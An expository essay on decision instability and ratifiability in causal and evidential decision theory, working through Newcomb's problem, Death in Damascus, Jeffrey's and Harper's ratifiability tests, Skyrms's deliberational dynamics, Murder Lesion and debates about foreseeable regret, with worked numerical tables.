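# Decision instability and ratifiability in causal and evidential decision theory

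## What makes a decision unstable, and when is an option ratifiable?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Its standard advice is to take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This advice can be hard to follow when a choice is itself evidence about its outcome. An agent leaning towards one option may take that leaning as evidence about the circumstances and conclude that a different option would do better in them. A decision problem is unstable when choosing any of the basic options gives the agent reason to prefer another.

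The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for such cases in 1983, called ratifiability. An option is ratifiable if it is at least as good as every alternative, supposing the agent has chosen it. Whether an agent runs into instability depends on which of two rival methods they use to compute expected utility.

### Two ways of weighting outcomes

Both theories describe a problem by its options and its states. A state, K in the formulas, is a way the world might be that settles what each option would lead to and that the agent cannot influence. Write u(A & K) for the value of the outcome when the agent takes option A in state K. Causal decision theory ranks options by

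U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A & K)

where the sum runs over all the states and P(K) is the agent's present probability for K. Evidential decision theory, which Jeffrey set out in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, ranks them by

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A & K)

where P(K | A) is the probability of K given that the agent does A. The letters come from Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. V measures how welcome the news of the act would be, and U measures how well the act would serve the agent's goals. Gibbard and Harper computed U from the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I did A, K would obtain". The simpler formula above is David Lewis's, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* the two versions give the same advice in standard cases.

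The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever option the agent chooses, and utility is measured in dollars. Then V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, while V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box.

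In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. If q is the agent's present probability that the million is in the opaque box, then U(one box) = 1,000,000q and U(both boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever q is. As the agent becomes surer of taking both boxes, she also becomes surer that the opaque box is empty. This is bad news, but it gives her no reason to change her choice. Causal and evidential decision theory therefore disagree about Newcomb's problem, but the decision is stable under both.

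### Death in Damascus

A decision is unstable only if which option is better depends on which state obtains. Gibbard and Harper's example is an old tale that *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces back at least to the ninth century. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment had always been for Aleppo.

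Gibbard and Harper turned the tale into a decision problem by giving Death an appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if the book names the city he is in, and otherwise he lives. He knows this, and that nothing he does now can change the entry.

Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the book be right 90% of the time for either city. Let p be the man's act probability for Aleppo, meaning his own degree of belief, while he deliberates, that he will go there. His probability that the book names Aleppo is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. He survives in Aleppo if the book names Damascus, and in Damascus if it names Aleppo, so

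U(Aleppo) = 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = 9 − 8p

U(Damascus) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p

| Act probability of Aleppo | Probability that the book names Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

The better option changes at p = 0.5. Each city looks better than the other when the man thinks he will probably not go there, and looks worse as he becomes more confident that he will. In Armendt's description, the man's evaluation of the two cities changes his belief about where he will go, which changes his belief about what the book contains, which in turn reverses his evaluation.

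In evidential decision theory, by contrast, the comparison doesn't change as the man leans toward one city or the other. Given that he goes to Aleppo, the book names Aleppo with probability 0.9, so V(Aleppo) = 0.1 × 10 = 1. The same calculation gives V(Damascus) = 1, and the act probability p appears in neither. Harper (1986) wrote in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* that, on this view, the man is in the unfortunate position of having two equally bad alternatives. Harper also considered a small bonus for staying, since the man could visit his mother. Adding 0.5 to both Damascus outcomes on the scale used here raises V(Damascus) to 1.5, so an evidential agent stays. A causal agent who decides to stay still finds Aleppo better, by 9 to 1.5. Reed Richter took examples of this kind to show that evidential decision theory is the better theory.

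The flipping therefore arises in causal decision theory, and an evidential agent faces it in only two special cases. In the first, deliberation changes the conditional probabilities themselves. Ellery Eells argued that agents who know their own beliefs and desires already have the evidence that their act would otherwise supply. If he is right, P(K | A) equals P(K) and V equals U, so the evidential agent reaches the same answers as the causal agent, with the same instability. In the second case, evidential decision theory adopts a ratifiability test, as Jeffrey for a time thought it should.

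### Jeffrey's test and the gap between decision and act

Newcomb's problem had persuaded Jeffrey that the act with the highest estimated desirability, V, can be the wrong one, and that a rational agent takes both boxes. He still wanted a theory free of causal notions, so in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) he kept V and changed the rule for using it. He defined a ratifiable decision as a decision to perform "an act of maximum estimated desirability", calculated using the probabilities the agent expects to have on finally deciding for that act. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's more romantic wording: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

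Jeffrey's ratifiability test relies on a distinction between deciding on an act and performing it. Something may stop the agent from carrying out the decision, such as a cerebral haemorrhage or a surreptitious dose of sodium pentothal, to use Jeffrey's examples. A change of mind does not count, because the decision is assumed to be final. Since such slips are possible, an agent who is certain of having decided to take both boxes can still ask what taking only one would indicate.

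In Newcomb's problem with the 90% predictor, suppose the agent has finally decided to take one box. If the predictor foresees decisions, the million is there with probability 0.9. A slip between decision and act is independent of the prediction, so the probability stays at 0.9 whether or not the agent carries out the decision. Taking one box then scores 900,000 and taking both scores 901,000, so the decision fails the test. If the agent has instead decided to take both, the million is there with probability 0.1, whatever the agent goes on to do. Taking both scores 101,000 and taking one scores 100,000, so the decision passes. In both cases, the act provides no evidence about the box beyond what the decision already provided, so taking both scores higher by the extra $1,000.

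All of this depends on the predictor foreseeing the decision. If the prediction tracks the act that the agent finally performs, slips included, the figures change:

| Final decision | Act performed | V if the prediction tracks the decision | V if the prediction tracks the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | 901,000 | 101,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | 100,000 | 900,000 |
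| Both boxes | Both boxes | 101,000 | 101,000 |

In the last column, the decision makes no difference. One-boxing is now ratifiable and two-boxing is not. Jeffrey introduced the test to avoid this verdict.

Bas van Fraassen raised this difficulty with a prisoner's dilemma, a case Jeffrey had used. Two prisoners sit in separate cells. If both confess, they serve four years each, and if neither does, they serve one year each. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does. But prisoners who think alike will take their own choice as strong evidence of the other's, so V is higher for silence. Only confessing passes Jeffrey's test, as long as one prisoner's failure to carry out a decision indicates nothing about the other prisoner. In van Fraassen's variant, whatever would stop one prisoner from carrying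 out a decision to confess would probably stop the other too, so silence is the only ratifiable choice.

Sobel doubted that the variant was realistic, since it is hard to believe that a haemorrhage will strike one prisoner if and only if it strikes the other. He thought its mere possibility was enough to show that the test fails, but he also gave a case with more natural assumptions. A cinema-goer wants popcorn and is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She is also nearly sure that the cinema flashes a subliminal "POPCORN!!!" on the screen when and only when popcorn is available, and that she will go to the lobby only if the signal moves her. Her going would be strong evidence that there is popcorn but would not cause there to be any, so she should stay in her seat.

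Jeffrey's test favors going to the lobby, which is the wrong act. Suppose she has decided to stay. If she went anyway, the most likely explanation would be that the signal had overcome her decision, so going looks better than staying. If she has instead decided to go, she is nearly certain that there is popcorn, and only an unrelated accident would keep her in her seat, so going looks better again. The test fails because Jeffrey needed slips between decision and act to be uninformative, and here a slip is informative, though only when she decides to stay and then goes.

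By then Jeffrey had changed his mind. He had defended the approach in 1981, but in the preface to the 1983 edition he wrote that it gives the right answer in many of the troublesome cases, but "alas! not all". In a 2004 book he again conceded that ratifiability does not always make evidential decision theory agree with causal decision theory. James Joyce raised a deeper objection in 2007. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the motivation for ratifiability appeals to causal relations, so even a version that gave all the right answers would not be a purely evidential theory.

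Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a formal reason to agree. Jeffrey's framework can express a precise test of ratifiability only after someone has sorted propositions into the agent's acts and the states the agent can't influence, and that sorting requires causal judgement. Anyone who has done the sorting can compute U directly, so they don't need ratifiability to derive two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

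### The causal version of the test

Philosophers kept using ratifiability after its original purpose lapsed because it was useful in causal decision theory. Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example that shows why it is needed. An agent must choose between a white box and a black box. The white box holds either a million dollars or one dollar, and the agent thinks the two equally likely, so U(white) is 500,000.50, far more than the black box could contain. But choosing white would reveal that a predictor has almost certainly put one dollar in the white box and a thousand in the black. A rule that uses only the agent's present probabilities ignores this, even though the agent can foresee it.

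Paul Weirich in 1985 and Harper in 1986 restated the test for such cases. They dropped Jeffrey's supposition of a decision and supposed the option itself. Define

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B & K)

U(B | A) is the causal expected utility of option B, computed with the beliefs the agent would have after deciding on option A, provided that deciding on A reliably leads to doing A. Option A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) is at least U(B | A) for every alternative B.

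Harper noted that the formula combines two kinds of hypothetical thinking. The agent first supposes that they take A and updates the probabilities of the states, because A is evidence about them. The agent then holds those probabilities fixed and asks how B would have done, because B would not have changed the states. In Death in Damascus, the man supposes that he goes to Aleppo, infers that Death is probably waiting there, and sees that he would do better in Damascus, because Death would still be in Aleppo.

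Skyrms pointed out that V(A) equals U(A | A). Evidential decision theory therefore compares U(A | A) with U(B | B), evaluating each option on the evidence that choosing it provides. The ratifiability test compares U(A | A) with U(B | A), evaluating both options on the evidence that choosing A provides. In the Damascus case, the two cities tie at 1 on the evidential comparison, but neither is ratifiable, because conditional on choosing either city, that city has a utility of 1 and the other has a utility of 9.

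Skyrms also proved that an option that stays ratifiable up to the moment of action has the highest U at that moment, provided that the probabilities of states given acts change continuously during deliberation. Once the agent is certain of doing A, P(K) and P(K | A) are equal, so U(B) and U(B | A) are equal too, and A will not look like a mistake if it is still ratifiable.

### One ratifiable option, several, or none

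Newcomb's problem has exactly one ratifiable option, which is taking both boxes. If you decide to take both, taking both has the higher expected utility, since U(both | both) is 101,000 and U(one | both) is 100,000. If you decide to take one, taking both is still better, since U(both | one) is 901,000 and U(one | one) is 900,000. Jeffrey's version gave the same figures when the prediction tracked the decision. The causal version does not need that assumption, because its utilities do not depend on what a slip between decision and act would indicate about the prediction.

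A coordination problem has more than one ratifiable option. In Skyrms's Nice Demon case, a benevolent predictor, whom the agent trusts completely, arranges for the agent to receive 1 for taking the first option or 2 for taking the second if the prediction was right, and nothing if it was wrong. On the supposition that the agent takes the first option, that option scores 1 and the second scores 0. On the supposition that the agent takes the second, that option scores 2 and the first scores 0. Both options are therefore ratifiable, and the test doesn't determine which to take. V is higher for the second option, but U may be higher for the first. If the agent starts out 90% confident of taking the first option, U is 0.9 for that option and 0.2 for the second, because the agent already expects to take the first.

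In Sobel's popcorn case, too, both options are ratifiable under the causal test. If the cinema-goer supposes that she goes for popcorn, there is probably some and going is best; if she supposes that she stays, there is probably none and staying is best. Harper advised choosing the ratifiable option with the highest U on present beliefs. By this rule, she stays in her seat, as Sobel wanted, but the agent in the Nice Demon gets the smaller reward.

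In Death in Damascus, neither going to Aleppo nor going to Damascus is ratifiable. If you decide on Aleppo, going to Damascus has the higher expected utility, because U(Aleppo | Aleppo) is 1 and U(Damascus | Aleppo) is 9. Likewise, U(Damascus | Damascus) is 1 and U(Aleppo | Damascus) is 9. A mixed act, such as tossing a coin to pick the city, can be ratifiable if Death can't predict the result of the toss.

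When no option is ratifiable, agents who know that they are rational can be left with no coherent set of beliefs. Skyrms considered agents who know in advance that they will maximise U on whatever beliefs they have when they act, and who know how they would break a tie. He proved that such agents must be certain of taking a ratifiable option. In Newcomb's problem, they are therefore certain that they will take both boxes. In his Mean Demon, a relative of Death in Damascus, a perfect predictor imposes a loss of 50 on one option or 100 on the other. Neither option is ratifiable, so no coherent set of beliefs fits the assumptions. If the agents do not know how they would break ties, exactly one set of beliefs fits: probability 2/3 for the option that risks 50 and 1/3 for the option that risks 100. Both options then have the same U, about −33, so agents who know that they will maximise U still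 do not know which option they will take.

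## Can randomising or thinking longer produce a stable choice?

Harper held that only ratifiable options are admissible, which rules out deciding on either city in Death in Damascus. But he thought the man could instead perform a mixed act, letting a chance device send him to each city with a set probability. Game theorists had long accepted that some games have a mixed strategy as their solution, and Harper treated Death in Damascus as such a game, with Death as the other player.

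### Tossing a coin

Suppose the man decides to toss a fair coin and go to Aleppo if it lands heads. Death may foresee the toss but not how the coin will land, so the man's probability that the book names Aleppo is 0.5. U is then 5 for each city, and so also for the toss, which gives him an even chance of each. No alternative has a higher U than the toss, so the toss is ratifiable.

A biased coin fails the test. Suppose it gives Aleppo a chance of 0.7, and the man's beliefs about the book depend on that chance in the same way they depended on his act probability. His probability that the book names Aleppo is then 0.66, so going to Damascus scores 6.6 and tossing the coin scores only 4.36.

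Harper also used mixed acts to answer Richter's proposed counterexample to causal decision theory. Two partners choose separately between the same two options, and each expects the other to make the same choice. Each gets 10 if both take the first option and 100 if they take different ones, but loses 1,000 if both take the second. Richter thought it obvious that the agent should take the first option, which is not ratifiable. Harper proposed taking it with probability 0.9244. If the partner uses the same mixture, the agent's expected payoff is 16.8, compared with 10 if both simply take the first option.

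In Skyrms's shell game, mixed acts rescue the ratifiability test from a bad verdict. An agent picks one of three shells after a very good predictor has placed the money:

| Predicted choice | Under shell 1 | Under shell 2 | Under shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| Shell 3 | $0 | $200 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable shell, and it is worth ten cents. But a mixed act that takes shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and it is worth about $73.

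All this depends on the agent being able to randomise without penalty, which was Weirich's (1988) objection to Harper's proposal. Suppose Death kills anyone who leaves the choice to a coin. The toss is now worth 0, while each city is still worth 5 on the supposition that the man tosses, so the toss is not ratifiable. Neither city is ratifiable either. A small fee for tossing has the same effect, since a toss worth 4.9 is still worse than a city worth 5. Weirich's own remedy went beyond pure causal decision theory by adding a second kind of expected utility for choosing among ratifiable options. He proved that his rule gives a solution in every finite decision problem.

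Harper thought that the man might not need a coin. If reasoning leaves him evenly torn between the cities, he is himself a chance device, and acting on a whim would amount to the same mixed act. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, describes a case in which such indecision would be fatal. Death predicts the man's act correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister will kill him at once if he ends up unsure what he will do. Going straight to either city gives him a 40% chance of survival, yet neither city is ratifiable, because once he decided on one, he would have a 60% chance of surviving in the other. Schwarz is tempted to say that the man should just pick a city. He is not sure whether decision theory should forbid every response here, give no verdict, or supply a backup rule.

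### Deliberation as a calculation

Skyrms modelled how an agent might reason their way to an even balance. In the version that Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, sets out, the agent starts with some probability for each act and repeats four steps:

1. Compute U for each option on present beliefs.
2. Average these utilities, weighting each by its act probability.
3. Shift probability towards the options that beat the average.
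4. Revise the probabilities of the states to fit the new act probabilities.

The agent has reached a deliberational equilibrium when further rounds change nothing. Skyrms took one rule for step 3 from models of evolution and called it the Darwin rule. For the man in Damascus it is

new p = p × U(Aleppo) / average U

where p is again his act probability for Aleppo. If he starts at 0.6, the rounds go as follows:

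| Round | p | Probability that the book names Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.580 | 4.20 | 5.80 | 4.84 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 4.83 | 5.17 | 4.99 |
| 2 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 4.97 | 5.03 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 4.99 | 5.01 | 5.00 |

Each round moves p about four-fifths of the remaining way to 0.5. The rule fails only if he starts out certain of his choice. If he is certain he will choose Aleppo (p = 1), the rule multiplies Damascus's probability of zero, which stays at zero even though Damascus is worth 9 and Aleppo 1.

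Now suppose the journey to Aleppo reduces utility by 1. U(Aleppo) falls to 8 − 8p and U(Damascus) stays at 1 + 8p, so both equal 4.5 at p = 0.4375. Starting from p = 0.6, the rule moves p to about 0.453, then 0.439. A fair coin is no longer ratifiable, because if the man supposes that he tosses it, Damascus is worth 5, Aleppo 4 and the toss 4.5. He needs a coin that slightly favours Damascus. Harper kept the equilibrium at one half even after adding a bonus for staying, but he assumed that Death would go to whichever city the man favoured, however slightly. The figure of 0.4375 instead assumes that the man's beliefs about the book change gradually with p.

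Large steps can prevent the process from settling. Another of Skyrms's rules has an index of caution, k, and a higher k means smaller steps. If one of two options has probability r and beats the average by c, its new probability is (kr + c)/(k + c). In the problem without a travel cost, starting from p = 0.6 with k = 10, p goes to 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. With k = 1, it goes to 0.31, 0.78 and 0.17, so the man overshoots 0.5 by more each time. Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, an online reference article, describes the extreme case, in which the agent switches entirely to whichever city now looks safe and loops forever.

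Small steps do not always lead to an equilibrium when there are more than two options. Suppose three boxes are arranged in a ring, and a perfect predictor puts 1 in the box it expects the agent to take, 2 in the next box round, and nothing in the third. Whichever box she expects to take, the next one looks better. All three are worth 1 when each has probability 1/3, but an agent who starts anywhere else never reaches this equilibrium under the Darwin rule. The average utility is always 1, so each round multiplies the product of the three act probabilities by the product of the three utilities. The utilities always sum to 3, so their product is less than 1 unless they are equal. The product of the act probabilities therefore keeps shrinking, and since it is greatest at the equilibrium, the agent moves away from it. If she adjusts continuously instead of in rounds, her probabilities circle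 the equilibrium forever.

An equilibrium can exist without the agent reaching it. Skyrms showed that one exists whenever beliefs about the states respond continuously to the act probabilities, but noted that a deliberator who does not look ahead to the moment of action may fail to converge. In the ring of boxes, whether the agent circles or spirals outwards depends on how she updates, which the problem does not specify. *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory* (Lauro and Huttegger 2020) uses the term "structural instability" for cases where the decision situation does not settle such qualitative features of deliberation.

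The starting point also matters when there are several equilibria. In the Nice Demon case, an agent whose probability for the first option starts above 2/3 ends up certain of taking it, and gets 1 when she could have had 2. Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* raises such results as a possible problem for Skyrms's model. It also asks why discovering that an option has the higher expected utility should make an agent slightly more confident of taking it. Harper's complaint concerned a two-player game in which equal starting probabilities lead one player to a safe payoff of 0.6. He argued that rational players would reach an outcome worth 1 to that player, so the theory needs an account of which starting points are reasonable.

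Even when deliberation settles at p = 0.5, the man has not yet acted. He has a belief about what he will do, and further calculation gives him no reason to change it. Harper reads this as a default mixed act, the best estimate of the chances of his taking each option if he were forced to choose at that moment. Frank Arntzenius treats it only as a state of belief, whereas Joyce allows the agent to take either option once deliberation has settled.

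A state of indecision can also be worth less than the matching mixed act. If the man tosses an unpredictable coin, he survives half the time. If he is still undecided when he goes to one of the cities, the book may still be right 90% of the time about where he goes, leaving him a 10% chance of survival. Skyrms's average gives 5 in both cases, but Schwarz thinks it is the wrong measure when Death can foresee how indecision will resolve. On his view, indecision is then worth 1 here, while the undecided man still values each city at 5. Indecision is therefore not an equilibrium, and the problem has no other.

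In a comment on Schwarz's post, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow replied that defenders of the deliberational theory should not treat indecision as an option. He argued that if they do, the theory will both require and forbid the man to be undecided between the cities. Schwarz agreed that indecision is not a further option, but he thought that any theory on which deliberation can end in indecision has to count the harm of ending there.

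### Can a deliberating agent have act probabilities?

Skyrms's method requires the man to start with some probability for going to Aleppo. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) defends a view that implies the man has none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi holds that agents, while deliberating, have no degrees of belief about which act they will perform. He therefore rejects any decision theory that assigns probabilities to the agent's own acts.

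Joyce replied in 2002 that causal decision theory doesn't need act probabilities, because U can be computed from the probabilities of states. This defends the theory but does not help Skyrms's method, which does need them. Joyce's other claim, that a deliberating agent may legitimately have such probabilities, matters more here. A common way to measure degrees of belief is to see which bets a person will accept. This can fail for one's own acts, since a man who stands to win money by going to Aleppo has a new reason to go, and so the bet changes the belief it was meant to measure. That is a reason to distrust the bet as a measure, but it does not show that the man has no degree of belief about whether he will go.

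Joyce later added a principle of evidential autonomy, under which agents who regard themselves as free need not match their beliefs about their own acts to their prior evidence, because deciding gives them new evidence. Liu and Price argue that Joyce's disagreement with Levi is essentially terminological, since they use "intention", "prediction" and "belief" differently. They also argue that Joyce himself is committed to a version of Levi's thesis. If so, p may be closer to a developing intention than to a forecast. For Skyrms's method to work, the man would still have to treat p as evidence about the book, because step 4 depends on it.

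### Deliberation in evidential decision theory

An agent who ranks options by V can also learn from deliberating. If Eells is right that self-knowledge makes V agree with U, such an agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose she felt a tickle in her little finger whenever the million was in the box. Once she had checked for the tickle, her choice would give her no more evidence about the box. Eells assumed that whatever lets the predictor foresee a rational agent's choice can affect that choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If so, knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which became known as a metatickle, would have the same effect as checking for the tickle. David Lewis objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires this well, and that decision theory should advise them too.

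Skyrms had a different objection, which Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains. Even an agent who can learn about her own attitudes may stop deliberating too early. Let d be the amount by which P(million | one box) exceeds P(million | both boxes). Then

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 1,000,000d − 1,000

so taking one box looks better whenever d is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that d is large while the agent is undecided and shrinks continuously to zero as she becomes certain of either act. An undecided agent therefore moves towards taking one box. Near certainty, d falls to 0.001, the options tie and she stops.

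For example, let q be her probability of taking both boxes and suppose d = 3.2q(1 − q), so d is 0.8 when q is 0.5. She then gets stuck at a q of about 0.0003. She would end up certain of taking both boxes only if she started with q above about 0.9997.

Eells replied that agents feel some urgency to act and so avoid getting stuck. Huttegger answers that evidential decision theory doesn't include urgency, so adding it creates a new theory, and that it is unclear whether urgency would lead the agent to take two boxes or one. He instead changes Skyrms's assumption about d, the difference between the two conditional probabilities. In his version, d keeps shrinking as the agent learns about herself, regardless of how her act probabilities change. When the options tie at d = 0.001, she carries on reflecting, d falls further, and taking both boxes becomes better. She may lean towards one box for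 a while, but she ends up certain that she will take both.

The repair works as long as reflection brings d below 0.001 and keeps it there. Huttegger accepts that this may not happen if the agent believes the predictor knows something about how she decides that she cannot discover by reflection. He describes such an agent as not acting with integrity, because she thinks something besides her beliefs, desires and decision rule influences her choice.

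Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applied Huttegger's model to the version with a travel cost of 1. Write a for the probability that the book names Aleppo given that the man stays in Damascus, and b for its probability given that he goes to Aleppo. Then

V(Damascus) = 10a

V(Aleppo) = 9 − 10b

and the cities tie when a + b = 0.9. If the book is 90% reliable, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9. They add up to 1, so Damascus looks better. Khan considers it plausible that a and b would move towards each other by equal amounts and meet at their average. Their sum then never changes, so Damascus stays ahead throughout, and the man ends up certain of staying. If b had started at 0.75, the sum would have been 0.85 and he would have ended up certain of going. A causal deliberator facing the 90% reliable book would instead end at p = 0.4375.

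Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty because a tie there depends on the difference between the two conditional probabilities, which shrinks however they approach each other, whereas a tie in Death in Damascus depends on their sum. Khan shows that an evidential deliberator who does not start with exactly the right probabilities can reach the causal equilibrium only if the conditional probabilities do not take the shortest path towards each other and the act probability reaches exactly the right value just as the correlation disappears. Khan calls these assumptions questionable and the resulting agreement forced, and evidential decision theory itself gives no reason to expect such precise timing.

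## Is it irrational to choose an option you know you will regret?

Even at equilibrium, the man in Damascus can foresee that he will regret whichever city he picks. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes his choice irrational. Death in Damascus does little to settle the question, because the two cities are so alike. Later writers looked for problems in which one option seems clearly more sensible.

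### Murder Lesion

In 2007 Andy Egan published examples that he took to refute causal decision theory. In one, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She is a trained shot and expects that she would hit him, which would be very good for her. Missing would be very bad, because Alfred always finds out about such attempts. But Mary knows that a certain brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim at the critical moment, and that most people who shoot have it. Egan and the people he consulted found it clear that she should not shoot.

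James Joyce put numbers on the case. Mary thinks there is a 20% chance that she has the lesion. Shooting is worth −30 if she has it and 10 if she doesn't, while refraining is worth 0 either way. On these beliefs U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so a causal agent prefers to shoot. But the probability of a lesion is 2/3 given that she shoots and only 1/18 given that she refrains:

| Mary's beliefs | Probability of a lesion | U(shoot) | U(refrain) |
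|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| On deciding to shoot | 2/3 | −16.7 | 0 |
| On deciding to refrain | 1/18 | 7.8 | 0 |
| At equilibrium | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Neither act is ratifiable. If s is her probability of shooting, her probability of having the lesion is 1/18 + (11/18)s, which reaches 0.25 when s is 7/22, or about 0.32. Since s began at about 0.24, she ends her deliberation slightly more inclined to shoot. An evidential agent compares −16.7 for shooting with 0 for refraining and refrains, as Egan thought she should.

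Egan's general complaint was that it is irrational to choose an option "that you confidently expect will cause the worse outcome". By that standard, shooting is irrational once Mary has decided to shoot, but refraining is also irrational once she has decided to refrain, because she is then 17/18 sure that shooting would have turned out better.

Armendt thinks Egan misdescribed causal decision theory. Egan took it to evaluate options while holding fixed the agent's initial views about how the world works, but the theory uses her current views. Shooting is the better act given Mary's initial beliefs. When she comes to expect that she will shoot, she concludes that she probably has the lesion, and refraining then has the higher U. Armendt thinks the intuition against shooting comes from taking one step of deliberation and stopping there. Another step would make shooting attractive again, and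 Egan gives no reason for stopping after the first.

This is a good reply to the charge that causal decision theory simply recommends that Mary shoot, but it explains less well why so few people find the second step compelling. One possible explanation, based on the table, is that mistakenly shooting would be more than twice as bad as mistakenly refraining.

### Three views of foreseeable regret

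Frank Arntzenius thinks that the instability is a real problem for causal decision theory. A rational person, argues Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, should not be able to foresee regretting her own decisions. He calls this Piaf's maxim, after Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien", and gives one version of it a formal statement, Desire Reflection:

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Here Des₁(X) is how desirable X is to the agent now, and the right-hand side is her present expectation of how desirable X will be to her at a later time. The principle allows tastes to change, so you can like bananas today and know that you will like oranges tomorrow. But it rules out preferring, today, a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will prefer an orange for that lunch.

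Arntzenius needs only a weaker principle, that merely learning new evidence should never produce a violation. He defends it with an analogy. If a friend shares your values and initial beliefs, then learns something he isn't allowed to tell you, you should take his advice about what to do. Your future self, if she differs from you only in knowing more, is in the same position as the friend.

Evidential decision theory violates even the weaker principle. Arntzenius uses a Newcomb problem in which the opaque box contains $10 or nothing, the other box contains $1, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. V is 9 for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both, so the theory recommends taking only the opaque box. The agent types her choice into a computer, and an hour later someone will read it and pay her. In the meantime she sees what is in the boxes, but she isn't quite sure what she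 typed. If the opaque box is empty, taking both is worth 1 and taking only the opaque box is worth 0. If it is full, taking both is worth 11 and taking only the opaque box is worth 10. So she knows when she types that she will later hope she typed "both", whatever the opaque box contains.

The formal reason is that an agent's present probability for a state equals her present expectation of her later probability for it, but this equality can fail for the conditional probabilities that V uses. U uses only unconditional probabilities of states, so a causal agent passes the test as long as the states are detailed enough to determine what each act would lead to, or at least the chances of each outcome.

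Mary can satisfy Desire Reflection and still regret her choice. At equilibrium in Murder Lesion, she expects to value shooting at −16.7 with probability 7/22 and at 7.8 with probability 15/22. The average is 0, which is the value she assigns to shooting now, so she satisfies Desire Reflection. Yet whichever act she performs, she will wish she had performed the other. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, therefore warns against conflating the two principles. The argument against evidential decision theory relies on Desire Reflection, whereas the complaint about instability relies on the broader maxim against choosing an option you know you will regret.

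As a remedy, Arntzenius requires a rational person always to be in deliberational equilibrium. He counts acting from that state as a mixed act, so Mary makes a mixed decision that gives shooting a probability of 7/22. She has no reason to change this decision when she makes it, but she will once she finds out which act she is performing. The remedy therefore works only if the requirement to avoid regret applies to the mixed decision and not to the act that follows.

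Plommer argues that Arntzenius miscalculates the value of the mixed decision, and that Mary would regret it too. Plommer illustrates the mistake with a bet about two pets, Tom and Tim, brothers who are equally likely to be cats or dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But if you must bet that Tim is a dog when Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose, although each bet is fair on its own and you are equally likely to end up with either. Mary's mixed decision has the same flaw if the lesion is still correlated with the act that results from the decision. Its value is then 7/22 × (−16.7) + 15/22 × 0, or about −5.3, while refraining outright is worth 0. Schwarz had the same worry about indecision in Death in Damascus.

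Joyce reaches equilibrium by a different route, which Plommer tentatively prefers. Joyce holds that an agent should not decide while she can still get relevant evidence without giving anything up. Mary's own leanings are evidence about the lesion, and she can keep consulting them until they stop changing. She can judge her options only after that, and since they tie, she may pick either. Someone who shoots or refrains straight away has decided too early. But Skyrms's work on ties brings out a problem. If Mary knows that she would break the tie by refraining, she is nearly sure to refrain, so she is no longer at equilibrium.

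On Joyce's view, Mary's foreseeable regret is no further reason against either act. The regret would be seeing, on later evidence, that the other act had the higher U, and her equilibrium beliefs already account for that evidence. Subtracting something more for regret would count it twice. (If regret is an unpleasant feeling, it belongs in the values of the outcomes from the start.) The fact that −16.7 and 7.8 average to 0 supports Joyce against anyone who wants to keep U and add a penalty. But the average combines what Mary would learn by shooting with what she would learn by refraining. A critic who wants to judge each act only by the regret that act would bring is proposing a different measure from U, so the double-counting objection doesn't apply.

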